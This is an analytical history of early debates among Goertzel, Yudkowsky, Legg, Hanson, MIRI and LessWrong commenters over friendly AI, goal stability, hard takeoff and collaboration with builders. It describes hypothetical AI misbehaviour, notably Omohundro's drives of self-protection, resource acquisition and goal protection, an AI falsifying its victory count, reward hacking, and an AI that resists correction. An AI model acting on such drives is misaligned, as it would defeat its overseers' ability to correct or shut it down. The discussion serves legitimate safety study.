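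His doubt was about small errors. An AI that is trying to stay friendly might make a slight mistake while modifying itself and become a little worse at judging what is friendly. It would then use this poorer judgement for its next modification, and might make it poorer still. Ordering the AI never to change its concept of friendliness would not help much. Every concept in a mind gets its meaning from all the others, so everything the label referred to might change even if the label stayed the same.

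Whether such errors matter depends on whether anything corrects them. Suppose each modification moves the AI's idea of friendliness by one unit in a random direction along a line. After 10,000 modifications, the idea will typically be about 100 units from where it started. If the AI also removes a tenth of the accumulated error each time, the idea will typically stay within about 2.3 units of its starting point, however many modifications the AI makes. But the AI can remove errors only if it has a standard that has not drifted too.

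Goertzel thought the standard might have to be other people. Humans who talk to each other often keep roughly the same concepts, so an AI living among friendly humans might keep their concepts too. He added that this was not guaranteed to work. Like Yudkowsky's plan for an AI that treats its goals as hypotheses, his approach requires people to notice that the AI has gone wrong, and the AI to keep listening to them.

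In May the two men argued about whether anybody could predict the outcome. Goertzel compared the problem to the weather. People had made plausible arguments about the weather, he said, until they learned of Edward Lorenz's work on chaos. He thought nobody could really study goal stability until there were AIs about as intelligent as chimpanzees. Yudkowsky replied that a friendly AI would be an intelligent being making choices, and that anyone who saw only random drift was overlooking the forces that made it more than that. In his view, the builders would have failed if their finished AI looked like a complex dynamical system rather than a mind trying to improve itself.

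This describes the AI Yudkowsky hoped for but is no evidence that anybody could build it. The comparison with weather doesn't settle the question either. Nobody can forecast the temperature in New York on a particular day next year, but anybody can predict that July will be warmer than January. An AI's goals could likewise be predictable even if its thoughts weren't. To show this, somebody would have to find out what keeps the goals stable, as astronomers can explain the seasons by the tilt of the Earth.

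Three days later Yudkowsky (2002), in *Ben's Thoughts on AI Morality*, objected to the hierarchy itself. He thought Goertzel had confused the order of categories with the order of goals. "Furniture" is a more abstract category than "chair", but nobody wants a chair for the sake of having furniture. People's goals tend to centre on mid-level categories such as "chair", the most abstract ones they can still picture. Yudkowsky thought friendliness was largely made up of ideas at this level, and that an AI could learn to find them natural. He saw no great difficulty in keeping them stable even if they were very abstract, as long as the AI had some feedback from experience, perhaps just a programmer pressing a yes or no button.

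His point about categories is good, because being abstract does not make a concept important to an AI. His confidence in the button is harder to defend, given what he told Hibbard four years later about learning from examples.

Philip Sutton, who ran strategy for an Australian environmental company, took a position between them on the AGI list. He liked the idea of putting general values at the top. But he wanted developers to find a way to build in any value that was both general and very important, and to launch no general AI until they had built in every critical one. For instance, they might enable the AI to recognise clear examples of life and happiness early on, and let training extend these concepts. He also thought that built-in values could shape a young AI's character even if the AI later removed them.

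Sutton's condition would have stopped Goertzel, who had just explained that he could not program in the values Sutton meant. In practice, the condition requires builders to wait, as the Institute asked them to, but it doesn't require a proof.

### Can anyone solve friendliness without a design?

In a 2008 comment under Yudkowsky's *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, objected to the plan, which he summed up as solving friendliness before building a powerful AI. He thought people who tried this without a concrete design would probably miss some important things. He also expected solving friendliness to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so whoever followed the plan was unlikely to be the first to build one.

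Vladimir Nesov, another reader, replied that there was no point in moving faster without knowing that the plan led to a good outcome. He argued that a project that saved time by leaving out friendliness would only bring destruction sooner. He accepted that work on general AI might provide a crucial insight into friendliness, but he wanted people to do it only in order to learn.

Yudkowsky answered that problems of friendliness were problems of general AI in which large parts of the solution space had been "crossed out as unstable". He argued that nobody could add good behaviour as a separate module, because it had to be the whole design. Legg thought this strengthened his own case, because the Institute was attempting a harder version of the problem while allowing itself fewer methods, and so was even less likely to come first.

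Legg wanted to make the first powerful AI as safe as possible, since it was likely to be the one that mattered. He preferred a machine that would probably kill everyone to one that almost certainly would. Nesov largely agreed, writing that a plan with a 1% chance of success was worth using if disaster was otherwise 99.9% certain. They differed over how soon somebody else would build a dangerous AI, and therefore over how long careful people could wait.

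Nesov's reply settles the matter if there is only one project, but if there are several, a group that waits leaves the outcome to the others. Another commenter suggested combining the results, so that if one group finishes a theory of friendliness while another finishes an AI, the builders might use the theory.

This is a strong practical reason for wanting every builder to share the concern, since builders who don't care about friendliness won't use the theory. But if Yudkowsky was right that friendliness is not a module, they would also need a compatible design, which they would have to choose before the theory existed. Caring about friendliness also doesn't make builders able to achieve it. In *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, a LessWrong discussion of the value of persuading researchers, one participant complained that people were treating success as a magical result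 of caring about safety. A persuaded builder still has to create an AI that improves itself stably and learns the right goals, which may require completely different technology.

### The "Scary Idea"

In 2010 Goertzel wrote on his blog about OpenCog, an open-source successor to Novamente. Many readers influenced by the Institute commented that creating a general AI without a proof of friendliness was essentially the same as killing everyone, and that they hoped his project would fail. One compared doing so to committing the Holocaust. Goertzel had until recently held the title of Director of Research at the Institute and was still one of its advisers. That October he answered with an essay, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) also published.

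By the "Scary Idea" he meant the claim that people who move towards advanced general AI without a provably safe design are highly likely to bring the human race to an involuntary end. Goertzel agreed that general AI carried significant risks and could, in the worst case, wipe out humanity. He objected to "highly likely". He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and found no clear argument for it, so he constructed one himself:

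1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values may soon lose all respect for them.
3. Once an AI is intelligent enough, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff is very likely to end badly unless the AI had a provably friendly design at the start.

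He accepted that the argument made sense if the premises were true. He found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible, though he thought great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings. A commenter on LessWrong pointed to human psychopaths, who can be intelligent without empathy. Another noted that evolution gave animals both intelligence and empathy, which does not mean that one produces the other in a machine.

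Goertzel doubted that human values were fragile, because they had changed throughout history, already took many forms, and would go on changing alongside technology. One LessWrong reader thought he had misunderstood the premise. The reader argued that the difficulty was writing roughly human values into a machine at all, and that most programmers underestimated it and took shortcuts. This interpretation is better because human values have survived great changes in culture, but always in people with human brains, so history offers little evidence about whether they would survive the move to a machine.

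Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible but could not estimate the odds. He considered it very unlikely until an AI had obviously shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent human. He expected progress to that point to be fairly gradual, so people would have warning.

To find out who is right, researchers could measure how long each generation of AI takes to produce a better one without human help. If the first takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of generations fits into two years. If improvements get harder to find as fast as the AI gets better at finding them, every generation may take a year, and people have time to examine each one. Goertzel's prediction would be wrong if a system began to improve itself rapidly while still poor at most other things. Progress in systems that people help to design is weaker evidence, because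 it doesn't show what would happen without their help.

Goertzel had no strong opinion about how a hard takeoff would end if the AI seemed friendly but nobody had proved it, because that would depend on features of the AI that researchers had yet to discover. He worried more about nasty people who might use early general AIs for destruction, or hastily build a superhuman one that then did bad things of its own accord. A LessWrong reader asked how this differed from the Scary Idea. It is hard to see much difference, since Goertzel had described a careless project, which he assumed would not be his, producing an AI that nobody could control.

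Someone can find each of the Institute's steps likely without finding its conclusion highly likely. Suppose there is an 80% chance that general AI leads to a hard takeoff, an 80% chance that the AI's values are then wrong in some important way, and an 80% chance that nobody can then correct them. The probability of all three is about 51%. This supports Goertzel's complaint that the conclusion is not "highly likely", but nobody should carry on as usual when the risk is that high.

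The most persuasive reply on LessWrong came from someone who compared general AI to ordinary software. Programmers are bad at predicting what a complex program will do in situations they have not tested, and untested parts nearly always contain bugs. Nobody can test in advance how an AI will behave once it is powerful enough to kill everyone, so programmers should expect bugs there too. The AI might fix these bugs, but only if it agrees with the programmers about what counts as a bug. The argument assumes that such a bug would be fatal, although most bugs in ordinary software are only annoying. It does not assume that the AI is malicious or that its mind is chosen at random.

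Goertzel also claimed support from Robin Hanson, Nick Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, none of whom, he wrote, accepted the Scary Idea. Readers questioned whether this was true of Bostrom, who had warned about unfriendly AI in print. Hanson replied on his own blog, in *Goertzel on Friendly AI*. He still doubted that a single AI could suddenly take over the world. If one could, he thought there was only a remote chance that its makers would have constrained it with a provably friendly design. But he thought machine intelligence would probably make the economy grow suddenly faster, and that competition would inevitably produce creatures whose values people disliked. He found this acceptable, if not ideal, and compared it to the way people today hold different values from their ancestors. He therefore agreed with Goertzel that nobody should try to prevent it, but was far less hopeful that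 future AIs would care about what humans care about.

### Would a superintelligence keep a stupid goal?

Luke Muehlhauser, who had recently become the Institute's executive director, discussed the essay with Goertzel by email in early 2012. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) began by agreeing that general AI was likely this century, that it was a potential existential risk, and that making it turn out well would take careful effort. Pei Wang, who was also trying to build general AI, accepted much the same points, according to Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2012) in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*.

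Goertzel asked the Institute to publicly repudiate the Scary Idea, present a rigorous argument for it, or admit that it was an intuition without one. Muehlhauser chose the last for the time being. He wrote that the idea was common at the Institute but nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least to his satisfaction. He promised to write one for whatever he still believed after working through it. Goertzel said he would stop his own work if anyone gave him a rational argument that it would probably destroy humanity.

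That was a considerable admission, coming twelve years after the Institute began. Its 2010 paper on catastrophic risks had set out many of the steps, but argued only that disaster was a serious danger, not that it was almost certain. Goertzel had found the same gap in conversation. In 2010 Anna Salamon of the Institute told students at Rutgers University that a superhuman AI built without a careful theory of friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she said that a mind picked at random was very unlikely to be friendly. He objected that nobody planned to build a random mind. By his account, she then retreated to saying that there was some risk and it was better to be safe than sorry.

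Goertzel was right that builders don't choose an AI's design at random. He planned an AI with a friendly-looking goal system and a roughly human way of thinking, which people would raise with care and bring into society. Choosing deliberately makes a friendly AI much more likely than choosing at random, but builders may still fail if very few possible designs are friendly.

The two men then discussed an AI whose goal is to turn every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Muehlhauser thought it would keep this goal, like the car-painting AI. Goertzel doubted such an AI could exist. Pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computing power, so he expected any real mind to run partly on unconscious processes and to drift away from goals that were "out of sync with the Cosmos". He admitted he could not yet say precisely what this meant.

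In 2002 Goertzel argued that an AI's idea of friendliness might drift as it modified itself. To rely on this drift, he would need a reason why the same process should remove stupid goals and keep kind ones, and his only reason in 2012 was intuition.

*Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012) discusses Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", which holds that, in principle, how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit on what it ultimately wants. Goertzel, who did not care what was possible in principle, proposed an "interdependency thesis" instead, which holds that intelligence and goals are closely linked in the real world. For example, he thought a superintelligence whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi would probably end up doing something less idiotic. A reader pointed out that pi was a bad example, since intelligent people have happily spent their lives on it.

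Goertzel's distinction between what could exist and what people are likely to build is still fair. But if an AI's goals depend in practice on how people make it, a careless method can produce a bad goal as reliably as a careful method produces a good one.

Bostrom had also argued that some subgoals, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Goertzel accepted that these subgoals would be useful, but not that AIs would adopt them unless something like natural selection had shaped the AIs. Muehlhauser answered that an AI only has to be able to plan, because it will then do what it works out will help it reach its goal, whether or not it has ever had a competitor. Muehlhauser had the better argument on this point, but Goertzel was right that "a wide range" of goals is less than nearly all of them,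 and that nobody had shown his own design to be inside that range.

In his closing remarks Goertzel wrote that both sides had strong intuitions and much weaker arguments. Neither he nor Muehlhauser could prove whether OpenCog would turn out benevolent. But a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, while stopping someone else's takes either a watertight argument or a great deal of hysteria. Modern democracies usually work this way, which is sensible for most projects but much less so for one that might kill people who never agreed to the risk. Governments already expect drug makers to show that their medicines are safe before selling them.

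### Experiment first

In the essay that IEET carried, Goertzel recommended building early general AIs, such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot butlers. Researchers would study their ethics as well as their thinking and develop a theory from the results, rather than work one out in advance. Humanity would then decide together whether to build a superhuman AI, to pause, or to create an "AGI Nanny" that would watch over people and prevent disasters. In 2012, Goertzel and Joel Pitt turned this approach into nine proposals. Goertzel also accused those who would hold back advanced AI of killing his grandma, because people die every day of diseases that it might help to cure.

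MIRI later conceded much of Legg's point about needing a design. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* said that most of the work of aligning a smarter-than-human system was "difficult if not impossible" to begin without a working design for one, and it covered only questions that MIRI's researchers thought almost any advanced system would raise. The Institute's 2001 design also supports Legg's point, because it was for a hand-built goal system and developers went on to train their models instead.

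Researchers can test how far Goertzel's plan works by studying a fault in a small system, predicting how a larger one will behave, and then building the larger one to check. Chen and colleagues did something like this in 2026, when they found that their fixes still worked on somewhat larger models. If such predictions keep succeeding as systems become far more capable, it makes sense to experiment first. But if serious faults appear only above a certain level of ability, with no earlier sign of them, experiments on less capable systems will give false reassurance.

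Developers can't repeat the step from an AI that people can switch off to one that they can't, so they have no way to compare results if it fails. Goertzel's plan therefore needs a reliable theory before that step, though not before the first experiment, and his developers would have to recognise when they had reached that point. Theorists face the same step with even less data, so they would also benefit from the early experiments, if those were safe.

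### Proof or better odds

Goertzel also doubted that anybody could prove an AI safe. A proof about a real computer depends on the laws of physics, which scientists may revise. It also needs a precise goal, and nobody knew how to turn "friendliness" into one. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that might keep its original goal through repeated self-improvement, but it needed far too much computing power to build. He strongly suspected that any AI efficient enough to run on real machines would be unpredictable to some degree.

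A LessWrong user agreed that a complete proof was out of reach, since nobody had ever managed one for anything nearly as complex, but thought builders should get as close to one as they could. An AI that improves itself in steps has to check at each step that its successor shares its values. If each step carries a 1% chance of an error that nothing later corrects, the chance of getting through a hundred steps without one is about 37%. Standards that seem very good for an ordinary product may therefore be far too low for a self-improving AI. More checking lowers the risk but takes time, so somebody who steals the program and skips the checks will pull ahead.

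*Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a later LessWrong post critical of the Institute, argued for imperfect safety by comparing a 10% chance of complete safety with a 40% chance of measures that are 40% safe. Multiplying the figures gives a 10% chance of a good outcome for the first option and 16% for the second. The author expected projects like OpenCog to go ahead anyway, probably before the Institute had its proof, and wanted people to work on both approaches in parallel.

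Six percentage points is a small advantage when the guesses are this rough. If the imperfect measures were only 20% safe, their total would fall to 8% and the proof would be the better choice. The calculation also leaves out timing, because a proof that arrives after somebody else's AI is useless.

The deeper disagreement is over what happens when an AI's values are nearly right. If 95% of the right values gives people 95% of a good future, imperfect measures are valuable. But if the missing 5% is what keeps people alive or free, those measures may be almost useless. Researchers can investigate this by training systems on slightly wrong goals and gradually increasing their power to pursue those goals. It would support Goertzel if human judges found the results only slightly worse each time, and Yudkowsky if the results improved for a while and then collapsed. Reward hacking shows that such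 a collapse is possible, but it doesn't show that one is inevitable.

### Goertzel's answer in 2025

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, another MIRI researcher, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Goertzel responded within weeks and said that the core of his answer wasn't new. He still accepted that nobody could rule out human extinction but objected to the leap from there to near certainty. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply from the AI company Mechanize, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that the AI safety community had no standard argument to respond to and that the book did not supply the evidence needed to support its title. Goertzel had made much the same complaints in 2010.

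He had become more certain about values, though. In 2010 he was unsure whether intelligence brought empathy, but by 2025 he was arguing that certain kinds of minds naturally develop certain kinds of values. He noted that mammals are both more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles, and that language models had shown that training can influence how an AI behaves. He now described general AIs as "open-ended intelligences" that grow together with their surroundings, an idea he had discussed in *Superintelligence* (Goertzel 2015), a review that also covered books by Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

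Neither example supports his argument much. Mammals evolved to look after their young, which explains their warmth without reference to intelligence. And if training can make a language model kind, different training can make an equally capable one unkind, which is close to what the orthogonality thesis claims. Language models do support the more modest claim that people can, to some extent, teach a machine values without first writing them down as a precise goal.

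He had also become more impatient. In 2010 he had listed a pause as one choice humanity might make after studying early systems. Now he called halting development next to impossible and expected human-level AI around 2029, possibly a little sooner. He didn't think language models alone would reach that level. His team was building a different system, Hyperon, which he hoped would be capable of reflection and moral choice.

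His fears changed most. In 2010 he mainly feared that nasty people might get hold of an early AI. In 2025 he worried more that alarm about AI would drive development underground or lead to rules that handed control to a small elite. He also feared that AI would destroy jobs faster than poorer countries could support the people who lost them, leading to terrorism and repression just as general AI was maturing. His remedy was to have thousands or millions of people contribute to general AI and govern it, through decentralised platforms like the ones he runs.

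Goertzel has a professional interest in favoring wide participation, but it could plausibly stop one owner from imposing selfish goals. It does less to prevent accidents. If a single bad AI can do irreparable harm, giving many more people the means to build one is dangerous. Goertzel compared his approach to open-source software, which is often safer because many people can find and fix its faults. That comparison holds only if takeoff is slow enough to leave time for fixes.

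Goertzel also accused the book of treating beneficial AI as impossible. A reader of his article pointed out that the book's claim was narrower, applying only to a superintelligence built with anything remotely like current techniques. Goertzel's disagreement with the book is therefore partly about whether Hyperon differs enough from those techniques to fall outside that claim, and he conceded that Hyperon's design guaranteed nothing.

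## What joint work between builders and safety researchers was proposed and tried?

For a couple of years the Singularity Institute worked with Ben Goertzel, although they disagreed about whether general AI was likely to kill everyone. The Institute gave him a research title and paid programmers to work on his open-source project, OpenCog. Builders and safety advocates also met at conferences, most of which Goertzel or the Institute helped to organise. Most other plans for joint work were not carried out.

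### Asking the public first

In 2004 Goertzel wanted builders to investigate the dangers of general AI and then try to win public consent. Goertzel (2004), in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, used "Transcension" for any fundamental change that technology makes to life and mind, whether fast or slow. He saw two ways to approach it. Builders could let an AI improve itself without limit, guided by the values of happiness, growth and choice. Or they could create a stable AI, somewhat smarter than people, to stop anyone from developing dangerous technology. (This was an early version of the "AGI Nanny" he discussed in 2010.)

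His plan started with research on AIs below human level. The researchers would present their findings to everyone and run an educational programme, so that as many people as possible could make an informed judgement. If self-improving AI looked too dangerous, they would build the guardian and proceed slowly. If the danger looked acceptable compared with other dangers, they would build general AI as fast as they could and teach it the values they had chosen.

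Goertzel also had a practical reason for seeking consent. If most people would oppose the future that builders preferred, a slightly different one that more people accepted could be a better aim because it would be more likely to happen. He thought that promising people they could go on living on Earth as before would reduce opposition, but that nobody could guarantee it. Builders could then lie, persuade people that the risk was worth taking, or go ahead against their will, and he chose persuasion.

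He did not say what builders should do if persuasion failed. He opposed letting one person or a tiny team choose the AI's values, but he also doubted Hibbard's idea of an American-style democratic vote and left the alternatives for another essay. He noted that a small group could build general AI and change the world even if most people disliked the idea, so public consent depended on whether the builders were willing to wait for it. The five steps also gave safety researchers no separate role, which left the people who wanted to build the AI to report on its dangers.

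### Nine measures for an open project

Eight years later, Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, were more specific. Joel Pitt was a programmer who had worked on OpenCog. They thought nobody could guarantee a friendly AI, but that builders could improve the odds, though they couldn't estimate by how much. They recommended that builders:

1. Make the AI able to learn ethics in several ways, including from past cases, empathy, explicit reasoning and habit.
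2. Teach it in stages, as people teach children. It should learn to share before it studies abstract justice, and its teachers should follow their own principles.
3. Give it a stable hierarchy of goals, with a few at the top from which it derives the rest.
4. Keep the early stages of self-improvement fairly slow and involve people closely in them.
5. Link it to the "Global Brain", meaning the internet together with the people and computers connected to it.
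6. Help people with opposing views to work out values they can share.
7. Create a community of AIs that support each other and correct any member that goes wrong.
8. Advance AI software and the theory of AI ethics together, at a measured pace.
9. Develop advanced general AI sooner, not later.

The third measure was fairly close to Yudkowsky's 2001 design, except that OpenCog would spend some time on spontaneous activity that served no explicit goal. Goertzel and Pitt did not want to copy human motivation, because people are often unethical and nobody knows how a human-like mind would behave with far more power. But they had barely begun to apply this approach to friendliness. OpenCog's characters in a virtual world had goals such as maintaining their energy, reducing uncertainty and seeking company, and Goertzel and Pitt acknowledged that they had not chosen these goals to make the AI friendly.

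For the sixth measure, Goertzel and Pitt borrowed a method that had helped South Africans find a peaceful way out of apartheid. People from opposing sides imagine possible futures together in great detail, which builds trust and can produce ideas that neither side would have had alone. Goertzel and Pitt wanted internet tools that would let people do this worldwide, and they wanted to use the results to set an AI's top goals. They thought people should work out for themselves what humanity wants, rather than have a program do it, as Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. They admitted that the internet of 2012 often had the opposite effect, because it let people talk mainly to those who already agreed with them.

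Two of the measures depend heavily on a slow takeoff. People can take part in an AI's self-improvement only if the AI wants to consult them and they have time to answer. A community of AIs can restrain a member only while that member is not much more powerful than the rest, and Goertzel and Pitt conceded that such a community offers no protection against a hard (fast) takeoff. These measures would therefore not have reassured the Institute, which was mainly worried about a hard takeoff.

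### Building sooner and building carefully

Goertzel and Pitt thought that building general AI sooner would leave more time for ethical theory, so the last two measures need not conflict. Computers, programming languages and algorithms keep improving, so turning the same ideas into a working AI will take less time in ten years than it does today. If work starts early, development will be slow enough to revise the theory at each stage. If careful builders wait, a careless group may later use the better tools to rush ahead. Yudkowsky made a similar argument about growing computing power in 2001.

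Suppose, with invented numbers, that general AI takes 20 units of work, and that a team can do one unit a year in the first decade and two a year in the second. A team that starts now finishes in year 15, while one that starts in year 10 finishes in year 20. The early start gives theorists 15 years with a developing system to study instead of ten, but general AI arrives five years sooner.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how theorists learn. If they learn mostly from working systems, as Goertzel believed, the two measures are compatible. If they can learn as much from mathematics, as Yudkowsky hoped, an early start just gives them five fewer years to work. An early start also does no good unless somebody is working on the theory. Goertzel and Pitt complained that neither funders nor individual researchers paid much attention to AI ethics, and they expected more money for it only after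 AI had shown more exciting abilities, which would delay the theory even if software development began early.

Open-source development makes the problem harder, because a careless team can use whatever a careful team publishes. Goertzel and Pitt imagined one team building an AGI Nanny while another hurried to launch a self-improving AI, each with its own version of the same code. They still preferred openness, because outsiders can find flaws in public code and a secretive elite can be corrupted or overthrown. They also noted that terrorists rarely have the skills to turn published research into working technology. But the Institute was more worried about skilled programmers who meant no harm, who are best able to use the code.

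### Guidelines, refusals and safety help

LessWrong members suggested several ways for the Institute to influence builders without stopping them. *Publish AI Research Guidelines*, a short post, started from the idea that it is easier to steer researchers towards different work than to persuade them to quit. It proposed that the Institute recommend research that might help with friendliness and discourage research that could only help build an unfriendly AI. Unlike the 2001 Guidelines, this advice would be useful even to a researcher who didn't understand how to design a friendly AI.

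Someone at the Institute would have needed to understand every major area of AI well enough to judge it. The post also left open whether to name the most dangerous areas or leave them out, and naming them might attract the wrong people. A commenter believed that the Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's research group at Oxford, was already preparing guidelines and planned to involve the Singularity Institute.

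*Heading off a near-term AGI arms race* was a response to a $15 million investment in Vicarious, an AI start-up. It described a scenario in which this investment led to $450 million of similar projects over ten years, enough to pay for about 1,500 person-years of basic research on general AI. For comparison, one reply estimated that about 10,000 researchers already worked in AI-related fields.

Another participant in the thread wanted programmers to refuse to work on unsafe AI, arguing that they were in such demand that they could easily find other jobs. Because managers might mislead them about safety, programmers would need guidelines for recognising a dangerous project from the inside, or a confidential hotline. The participant also proposed a website where programmers could pledge anonymously to strike, so that nobody had to go first.

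A boycott by researchers would be difficult to make work. The projects imagined in the thread needed only about 150 researchers at any one time, so they could have filled every post even if 98% of the field had refused to join. A boycott would work better if very few people had the necessary skills, and one commenter did argue that ordinary AI research had little in common with work on general AI. Some readers raised the possibility of sabotage, but others objected that it would drive projects into secrecy, turn the public against anyone who warned about AI, and still miss most projects worldwide.

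*Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, the 2013 post that argued for imperfect safety measures, made the offer closest to joint engineering. It suggested that the Institute share its theoretical insights with projects such as OpenCog, whose builders might be better able to turn them into working safety mechanisms. These might include tools for confining an AI before it became too powerful.

Yudkowsky replied that he had seen many ideas that sounded 40% likely to work but that he knew had no chance. Because small risks add up over repeated self-modifications, a builder who expects a 60% chance of disaster may be facing a chance close to 100%. He advised anyone who wanted to add safety to an existing AI to choose one part of the problem and solve it in a way they could check. He suspected they would soon find the safety part harder to build than the AI.

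A reader suggested several imperfect layers of protection, including alarms that would go off if the AI entered dangerous territory. Yudkowsky accepted alarms as a fallback, provided the builders gave up on the design when one went off. He expected "meddling dabblers" to fix the immediate problem and carry on, which he considered suicidal. Safety researchers could have offered OpenCog alarms without first agreeing on a theory of friendliness. But a project would have to be concerned enough to abandon years of work over a warning, which is much harder than installing the alarm.

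### What to tell a friend

In January 2010, a friend of Stuart Armstrong's was about to start programming an AI and wanted to know how to make it safer. In *Advice for AI makers*, Armstrong (2010) asked LessWrong readers for suggestions that he might also turn into a "warning pack" for other builders. He thought "don't do it" was good advice but that his friend would probably ignore it. The friend's justification was that he was unlikely to get far enough to create much risk.

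Yudkowsky answered that friendly AI would take a group of geniuses a decade or two, and that there was no quick fix. He said that general AI was fortunately also very hard, which was why amateurs hadn't already killed everyone. Vladimir Nesov advised people who wanted to build a useful tool to learn statistics and machine learning, and those who wanted to work on friendliness to learn mathematics and computer science. He told would-be builders not to approach self-improving AI as an AI problem at all. Wei Dai doubted that builders could separate useful tools from self-improving AI so neatly, since any AI might realise that it could do its job better by building another AI.

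One commenter suggested connecting the AI to a device that could kill its programmer, and making the action that triggered the device look very valuable to the AI. The commenter reasoned that if the programmer was terrified before every test, the rest of the world would probably be safe. The suggestion was hardly practical, but it was a fair criticism of builders who trust their safety measures only when other people bear the risk.

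Yudkowsky told a beginner to give up or spend decades on the problem, though nine years earlier he would have had a list of design features to offer. That advice may have been honest, but it gave Armstrong very little to pass on to a friend who was going to start coding anyway.

### The Institute and OpenCog

Wei Dai soon asked in the thread how to persuade anyone to give up building general AI when the Institute's director of research, Goertzel, was helping the Chinese government to build it. Goertzel was then working with Hugo de Garis, another AI researcher, at Xiamen University on a Chinese government grant.

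The University of Maryland, Baltimore County's ebiquity profile, *Ben Goertzel*, lists him as the Institute's Director of Research, chief executive of Novamente and originator of OpenCog, all at the same time. OpenCog's web page *The Open Cognition Project* named the Institute as a founding sponsor and major source of funds, while Novamente contributed staff and other resources. In January 2008 the Institute began paying Gustavo Gama to work on OpenCog full time and Joel Pitt, who later wrote the nine measures with Goertzel, to work on it part time. Google paid 11 students to write code that summer, and 30 people attended a developers' meeting in California in October.

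The collaboration produced working software, including a shared store of knowledge, a scheduler for learning algorithms and a language-processing tool. OpenCog also aimed to develop "tools and protocols for AGI safety", but none of the components it listed was for safety. The Institute had funded the kind of work it wanted other people to delay, and neither side mentioned any safety conditions on the money in the surviving accounts.

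People gave different reasons for the end of the arrangement. According to Goertzel and Pitt, the Institute had come to prefer closed development. An Institute statement, quoted by a commenter in Armstrong's thread, suggests that the Institute had backed OpenCog and appointed Goertzel partly to look more credible. Critics had complained that the Institute wrote no code and that Yudkowsky had no academic credentials, but addressing these complaints changed nothing. Someone at the Institute later wrote that Goertzel had never received a salary and had long opposed its ideas. The same person was willing to call the appointment a mistake by Tyler Emerson, who had run the Institute at the time.

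These explanations are compatible. Goertzel and the Institute disagreed about whether builders should publish their work and whether a theory of friendliness had to come first, and he had already lost the title by the time of the "Scary Idea" dispute in October 2010. radical_negative_one writes in the LessWrong wiki entry *Ben Goertzel* that Goertzel held it in 2008, when the Institute was funding OpenCog. The break was not complete, as a later biography from the Brain Preservation Foundation still describes him as an adviser to MIRI.

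Yudkowsky's answer to Wei Dai weakens the partnership as an example of joint work more than any of this does. He wrote that he and Goertzel were each convinced that the other was "mostly harmless". When somebody asked how much of this was because Goertzel seemed unable to succeed and how much was because he thought sensibly about the risk, Yudkowsky replied, "Wholly perceived impotence." Because Yudkowsky expected Goertzel to fail, their partnership shows very little about how to work with a builder who might succeed.

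### The conferences

The Institute also ran the Singularity Summits, a series of public conferences that began in 2006, and Goertzel spoke at several. Covering the 2009 Summit, The New Atlantis (2009) reported that he had titled his 2006 talk "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity" and that seven years now remained, provided people really tried. Interest from the 2008 Summit also increased attendance at OpenCog's developers' meeting, and the future founders of DeepMind used the 2010 Summit to meet Peter Thiel, who invested in their company.

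Goertzel ran a small workshop on general AI in Bethesda, Maryland, in May 2006, then helped to organise a larger conference, AGI-08, at the University of Memphis in March 2008. In *ANNOUNCEMENT*, an email to the SL4 list, Goertzel (2007) invited anyone interested to attend. The conference was mainly technical, but it ended with a workshop on ethics and social consequences, because its organisers thought futurist meetings often discussed these without enough technical knowledge. The workshop included papers by Hibbard on open-source AI, by de Garis on a future war over superhuman machines, and by Goertzel and Stephan Bugaj on how an AI's ethics might mature.

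The most influential safety paper in the proceedings was *The Basic AI Drives* by Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist. He argued that nearly any advanced AI would develop certain drives unless its designers took care to prevent them, even if it had a goal as harmless as playing chess:

- It would protect itself, because a robot that somebody has switched off wins no games.
- It would acquire resources, because more computers would help it play better.
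- It would protect its goal, as the car-painting AI did.
- It would try to act rationally, because inconsistent choices waste resources.
- It would avoid "counterfeit utility", such as raising its own count of victories without playing, because that wins no games either.

The argument assumes an AI that plans consistently and cares about winning. An AI that instead cared about the count of its victories might falsify the count. Goertzel doubted that real minds would pursue goals so single-mindedly, but he and Pitt discussed the drives in their 2012 paper. Their seventh measure clearly shows a safety argument affecting a builder's proposals, since they based it on a later talk in which Omohundro argued that AIs of roughly equal power could keep each other in check.

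The next year's workshop continued the discussion. AGI-09's *Conference Schedule* lists a panel on hard takeoff, a talk by Robin Hanson on the economics of AI, and one by Selmer Bringsjord called "Unethical but Rule-Bound Robots Would Kill Us All". In December 2012 the Future of Humanity Institute hosted the AGI conference in Oxford, along with a meeting on the impacts of general AI. The Singularity Institute gave its prize for the best safety paper to Bill Hibbard, who had attacked its Guidelines nine years earlier. His paper proposed building an AI in two stages. In the first, the AI would only learn a model of its surroundings.

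These meetings let opponents test their arguments on each other and gave safety papers a technical audience, but they did not commit any project to changing its plans.

### How much concern was enough?

By October 2013 Yudkowsky had little interest in persuading builders. He and Luke Muehlhauser met Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, to discuss MIRI's strategy. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Jacob Steinhardt came with objections. MIRI (2014) published a summary of the conversation the following January.

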